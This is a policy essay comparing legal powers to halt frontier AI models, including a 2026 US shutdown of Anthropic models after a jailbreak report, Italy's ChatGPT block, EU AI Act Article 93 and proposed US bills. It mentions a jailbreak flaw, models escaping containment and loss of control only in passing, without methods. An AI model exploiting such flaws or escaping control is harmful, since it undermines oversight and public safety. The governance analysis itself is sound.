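| Reasons | Published in the order | None given |
| Evidence | Mostly visible in ChatGPT and on OpenAI's website | Unpublished report of a jailbreak |
| People covered | People in Italy | Foreign nationals everywhere |
| What the company did | Blocked Italy | Shut down worldwide |
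| Route of challenge | Appeal to a court within 60 days | Licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit |
| Who decided | President of an independent authority, then its board | A cabinet secretary |

Italy's order had the firmer legal basis, because OpenAI was clearly processing personal data and the GDPR clearly lets an authority stop that. The American order depended on treating a foreigner's conversation with a model as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Export laws are broad, though, and Reddie notes that the Commerce Department has repeatedly signalled that they cover advanced AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of these powers in this way.

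An appeal is of little use against a short order unless a judge can hear it within days. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that no law gave the department authority to impose the controls. The government lifted them a week later, leaving Legion with much less to challenge. In Italy, OpenAI restored its service long before the 60-day appeal period ended.

The export law was also poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but export controls restrict only foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the reported flaw open to every American user. The shutdown addressed the risk only because Anthropic did more than the letter required. Under a law written for AI models, the department could have ordered a fix and closer monitoring, or turned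 off Fable's coding features for a few days.

The Italian order was also broad. It covered all processing of Italians' data, although a narrower order might have started with children's data. But it affected only one country, and the regulator published conditions for lifting it.

### What speed cost

A government can be right to act on a warning it hasn't checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a model offline does society 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving it online with a serious flaw does 10. If a warning has a 20 percent chance of being correct, each day offline prevents an average of 2 units of harm and causes 1, so stopping the model is worthwhile even though four out of five such stops will be mistakes.

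Because so many stops are mistaken, the check has to be quick. A mistaken stop that lasts 18 days does six times as much harm as one that lasts three. The model should go back online once the check has brought the chance of a serious flaw below 10 percent.

The Commerce Department's mistake may therefore have been how it acted after the first night, not the order itself. Anthropic's engineers didn't meet officials in person until the Monday, and the department had no deadline for making a decision. If the government had a strong case, it could have told Anthropic the details confidentially and published a short summary. But some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because testing whether a repair works takes time. Anthropic's own testers had needed thousands of hours.

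Italy's order took effect so quickly that OpenAI had no hearing beforehand and the public got no explanation of the emergency. Both losses were fairly small, because OpenAI met the regulator's board within a week and the order would have lapsed if the board hadn't ratified it.

Rasser proposes something similar for the United States. A new agency would have 72 hours to review an urgent threat and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency explained it in writing within 30 days, with independent confirmation of the evidence. The government would have to prove its case throughout. That burden might be too heavy in the first few days, when little is known, but it seems right after a month.

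### Whose interests the orders served

Prosecutors suspect that the Garante went easy on ITA, a company it supervised. The American order raises the possibility of two other kinds of capture. A rival could use the veto to hurt a competitor, or the government could use it to punish a company it dislikes.

Amazon develops its own AI models, so it could gain from Anthropic's trouble. But it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and would lose money if Anthropic did badly. Its researchers may just have found a flaw and reported it, as they should. Rasser complains that the government seems to have acted on one company's word, which he calls "the very definition of capture". That goes a little too far, since officials can believe a company without serving its interests. But the next warning might come from a firm with worse motives, and the government would need a way to tell the difference.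 It could ask an independent team to reproduce the flaw and publish who had reported it.

There is more reason to suspect politics. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted that the military not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Three months later, another department shut down the company's best products without giving a reason, while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

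Some evidence suggests that the government's feud with Anthropic was not the reason for its order. The government also held back GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable feud with OpenAI, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. It threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only made a request of OpenAI, which may be because Fable was already on general release and GPT-5.6 wasn't. The security concern was probably real, and the feud may have made officials quicker to believe the worst. The evidence that would settle the question is secret, so people outside the government can do little more than guess.

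A veto can also be misused without anyone imposing it. A company that knows a minister could take its best model offline has a reason to give way on other matters, such as military contracts. This is the "prior compliance" that the Court of Justice described, except that here the company is trying to please the politicians. No public evidence suggests that the June agreement involved Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but only fragments of the agreement are public.

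An independent agency would make this kind of misuse harder. The president can dismiss Lutnick at will, so a regulator in his position can't easily refuse to act against a company the president dislikes, or insist on acting against one the president favours. European law would forbid that arrangement for a data protection authority. The Garante's troubles show that independence from ministers isn't enough, but Italian courts and prosecutors could at least examine its published decisions. The request to OpenAI would be much harder to examine, because when a company agrees to wait, there is no order for a court to review.

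## Legal powers to block frontier models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The United States still had no such law in early December 2026, which is why its government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June. Members of Congress have since proposed vetoes designed for AI, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill.

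Nearly everyone who wants a law agrees that the government should be able to stop a model that is about to cause a disaster. They disagree about models that are worrying but not immediately dangerous, and about whether officials should need a judge's permission.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, so officials should often hear about a model before the public does.

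The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start by asking the developer for documents. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can request access to the model and its source code, and a developer that refuses can be fined. METR and Transluce have no such legal right and depend on what Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show them.

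Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of 50 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.5 billion.

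The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Italy's data protection authority handled ChatGPT similarly, but it blocked the service before negotiating.

The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall, the harshest measure, adds no such condition to the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably still need strong evidence, since EU courts expect it to show that a milder measure wouldn't have worked.

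The Commission normally gives developers at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in an emergency. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

Article 93 lets the Commission stop the sale of a model, but developers don't need its permission to release one in Europe. If the AI Office is slow or short of staff, the model stays on sale. A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU, so people elsewhere could keep using the model.

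The power's other weakness is that its holder is not fully independent. EU law requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", but the AI Office is a department of the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. Officials might hesitate to recall an American company's best model during a trade dispute, even if no one told them to hold back.

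The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* gives for this power. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Four months of enforcement is too short to show how willing the Commission is to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

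### The American proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, making it the first of the main American bills to reach Congress. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess these developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

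Trahan has since rewritten the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined her new version. According to her 19 November summary, it would let states keep stronger laws, but she hadn't released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The wording of the power to block could still change.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it has no binding federal safety standards.

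Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Private organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The change might be smaller than it looks, since OpenAI already held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require people to oversee the work, which would in effect let it ban fully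 automated AI research.

The sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and a draft text on 2 December, and were still asking experts for suggestions. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

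The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the department could order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey. That last requirement would be useful whoever gave the orders, because a company with better controls could cut off only the people an order covered. In June, Anthropic shut its models down for everyone, although the government had barred only foreigners.

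Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

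| Law or proposal | Who can block a model | Where the evidence comes from | What allows a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The AI Office and experts it appoints | A block is "necessary and appropriate" |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Private organisations with a government licence | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verification organisations | The regulator hasn't approved the model |
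| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside companies | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Includes companies' incident reports | The government considers the model too dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, if Commerce petitions | Commerce's own case, plus evaluators who certify themselves | The court accepts the government's case |

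### Who would do the testing

Private testers could repeat the problem seen in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The risk is greatest under Anthropic's draft, which sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

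Licensing auditors would help, because the government could revoke the licence of one that was too lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a yearly check on auditors' independence in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. But a company that chooses its auditor can still look for the most lenient one with a licence. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who would license the auditors and who would pay them among the points to watch in the new Congress.

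Bogen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, doubts that testing is enough even if the testers are good, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". All the designs in the table are partly consistent with her view, since each gives somebody other than the tester a power to act on the results.

Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid the problem of payment. They would also be easier to provide for AI than for most industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be set up faster than a private assessment industry and be more independent.

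The institute was commenting on another framework, under which a developer could release its model if the government missed a deadline. It warned that such a rule would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Until 1962, American drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. If developers instead need approval before release, a staff shortage delays safe models. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for a bigger regulator, as drug companies eventually did when they agreed to pay the FDA's fees.

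### A cyber risk found a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday, and today an evaluator finds that the model can help a moderately skilled hacker break into hospital networks. The risk is serious but not imminent, because the hacker would still need months of work and there is no sign that anyone is planning an attack.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would still need approval to release the model, so the regulator could stop the release the same day by withholding approval. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that an attack was likely. The developer would have to fix the flaw or show that the evaluator was wrong. If the evaluator had made a mistake, the public would go without a safe model until someone noticed.

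Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could report the flaw, but probably nobody could stop the release. The commerce secretary could act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", and this attack is months away. The secretary might argue that the release itself is imminent, since nobody can recall a model once the developer publishes it for download. That argument seems reasonable, but the developer could challenge it in court. More realistically, the secretary could ask the developer to wait.

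Reporting rules wouldn't fill this gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" as something that has already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model, a loss of control or harm from a catastrophic risk. A flaw that an evaluator finds before it leads to an incident doesn't clearly fit that definition.

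Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have a week to learn about the flaw, investigate it independently, write a petition and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they usually require a threat of immediate, irreparable harm. If the case took six weeks, the model would have been public for five weeks before the judge ruled.

So the release would stop immediately under one design, probably go ahead under another, and most likely go ahead under the third during a legal dispute. The developer might well delay anyway, because a model that helped someone attack a hospital would badly damage its reputation, but a law is needed mainly for developers that wouldn't delay voluntarily.

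### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from an imminent threat. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, uses very similar numbers to define a catastrophic risk. That definition determines which dangers companies must plan for and report. The same numbers are much more restrictive when a threat must meet them before the government can block a model.

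One difficulty is how to count a harm that may never happen. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of helping hackers do $4 billion of damage in its first year, and a month's delay to fix it would cost $50 million. The expected loss without the fix is $200 million, so the delay is well worth it. But the most likely outcome is no damage, so the government would lose this case if it had to show that a billion-dollar loss was probable.

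A high threshold also leaves out harms that are widespread but individually small. If a model helped criminals steal $5,000 each from 100,000 people, the total would be $500 million, half of Anthropic's threshold. Bogen and others at the Center for Democracy & Technology have warned that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Neither Robodebt nor SyRI would have come close to meeting a definition based on deaths and very large costs from a single imminent threat. A veto over frontier models would be the wrong tool for such systems anyway, and courts and tribunals would still have to deal with them.

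The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the numbers. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense for a stop order, because officials should have an urgent reason to shut down a product that people already use. The requirement is much less suited to release decisions, since a model that nobody can use yet rarely poses an imminent threat. Waiting for one gives up the main advantage of checking a model beforehand.

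A very low threshold is also dangerous. If a law let officials block a model for any serious misuse, they could block whichever one they liked, because almost any capable model will help somebody commit a crime. Anthropic made a similar objection to the June order.

A sensible law could set different thresholds of evidence for different measures. A two-week hold on an unreleased model causes fairly little disruption, so "reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm" might be enough. A recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people use would need much stronger evidence. The SAFE AI Act seems closest to this, since it separates its emergency power from its ordinary power to block a release.

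### Why Anthropic's authorship matters

A company that writes the rules for its own regulator has an interest in making them hard to use. It can also ask for more, like the officials who write the budgets in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because Congress currently has no law to fall back on if it rejects the proposal.

Critics found several signs of self-interest in the draft. It tells the judge to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because the government's whole case would be about that harm. Still, a judge told to consider only the harm of a block may give that harm more weight.

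The draft would also override many state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than today. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic's experience with the government might have made it want a judge involved even if it sincerely supported regulation. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, and in June the Commerce Department restricted its best models without giving a reason. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about rules being enforced against it than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

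Hashim also says some parts of the draft improve on the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. His outline for a law, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests, and government authority to block models that seem unsafe. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A lawmaker who wants Anthropic's support should probably start from this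 outline and ignore the October draft.

### Aviation rules, a new agency or a judge

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued for regulating AI like aviation. The comparison is attractive because aviation regulators hold vetoes over both new designs and aircraft already flying, and because strict approval has been compatible with a large and profitable industry. It is weaker on testing, because engineers know far more about how wings fail than about how AI models fail. The Boeing 737 MAX also showed that approval gives little assurance of safety when the regulator depends on the company to point out the danger.

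Aviation rules also barely address the risk of political abuse, which is the strongest objection to most of the American bills. Under both the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, the veto would belong to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The secretary in 2026, Howard Lutnick, signed the unexplained order against Anthropic. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would also choose the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Senate wouldn't have to confirm the choice, although it confirms the department's other under secretaries.

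After the June order, Martijn Rasser proposed a review agency that would be insulated from political pressure and have 72 hours to examine an urgent threat. In the hospital example, if the agency treated the flaw as urgent, it could finish its first review on Thursday, four days before the release. Keeping the agency independent would be difficult after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

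That ruling makes Anthropic's insistence on a judge seem more reasonable than its critics suggest. Federal judges hold office for life, so they are among the few American officials a president can't remove for a decision he dislikes. In June, a judge would have asked the Commerce Department for its evidence.

A judge's approval can be quick. Police officers can get a search warrant within hours because they need only show probable cause. The delay in Anthropic's draft comes mostly from how much the government must prove and from the rule that it can't rely on the evaluator's work. Congress could let an official block a model for a few days, require a judge's approval on modest evidence to extend the block to a few weeks, and require full proof for anything longer. In the hospital example, this would stop the release before Monday, and an official who was merely acting on a grudge would have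 to justify the block to a judge within days.

### Innovation and China

Opponents argue that any such law would slow a valuable industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that replacing state AI laws with a single national rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern blocking frontier models, so it gives little indication of what a veto would cost.

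Companies have also complained about audits and having to share data with the government. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported such objections to the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have fined developers $1 million per violation, which would hardly have deterred a large developer that could easily earn more by releasing a model a day early. The audits would probably burden a smaller company with fewer lawyers more, and Bogen's group warned that regulation could become a "moat" that protects the biggest companies.

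President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A veto would hold back only the companies that obey American law, but how much that helps China depends on what the government blocks. If it blocks only a release, the developer can keep using the model for its own research and loses mainly sales. A block on training or internal use would reduce the developer's lead more, but would also address dangers such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before OpenAI had released the models.

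Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down enough for safety to keep up. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid the dispute about when to block each model, but Congress would still have to decide which models it covered, and somebody would have to test them.

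### Waiting for Congress, then for the law

None of the American proposals is likely to become law quickly. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

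Sponsors who expect a presidential veto may weaken their bills to avoid it, as Congress does in Cameron and McCarty's example. The president has already shown that he prefers the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies. A bill based on that accord might give the accord's auditors a legal right to publish before it gives anyone the power to block a model.

The SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, would give the commerce secretary the emergency power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, those measures would begin on 1 September 2028. A developer that finished a new model every 90 days could release six in the meantime.

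The emergency power wouldn't cover the hospital example, because the danger isn't immediate. For the first year and a half, the SAFE AI Act would probably let that release go ahead, much as the July FRONTIER Act would. After that, government evaluators would test the model before release, and the secretary could block it. The bill would therefore lack its main advantage over its rivals during what may be the most dangerous period. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

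Some of the wait is hard to avoid. CAISI would have to hire people, write standards and consult companies about them, and a rushed standard could block safe models or pass dangerous ones. The EU's wait was longer, as the Commission gained the power to enforce Article 93 two years after the AI Act entered into force. But standards could go out of date during the 18 months before anyone uses them. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, developers will need about a fifth as much by then.

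The FRONTIER Act's July version was quicker, with 180-day deadlines for its main rules, including those on licensing auditors. It covered less, since it left out binding safety standards. Congress could combine the two approaches by starting each part of the SAFE AI Act as soon as that part was ready. Government evaluators could begin work inside the companies within a few months, since they don't need finished standards. Until the standards existed, the secretary could have the power to delay a release for two weeks on the evaluators' advice, with a judge's approval required for anything longer.
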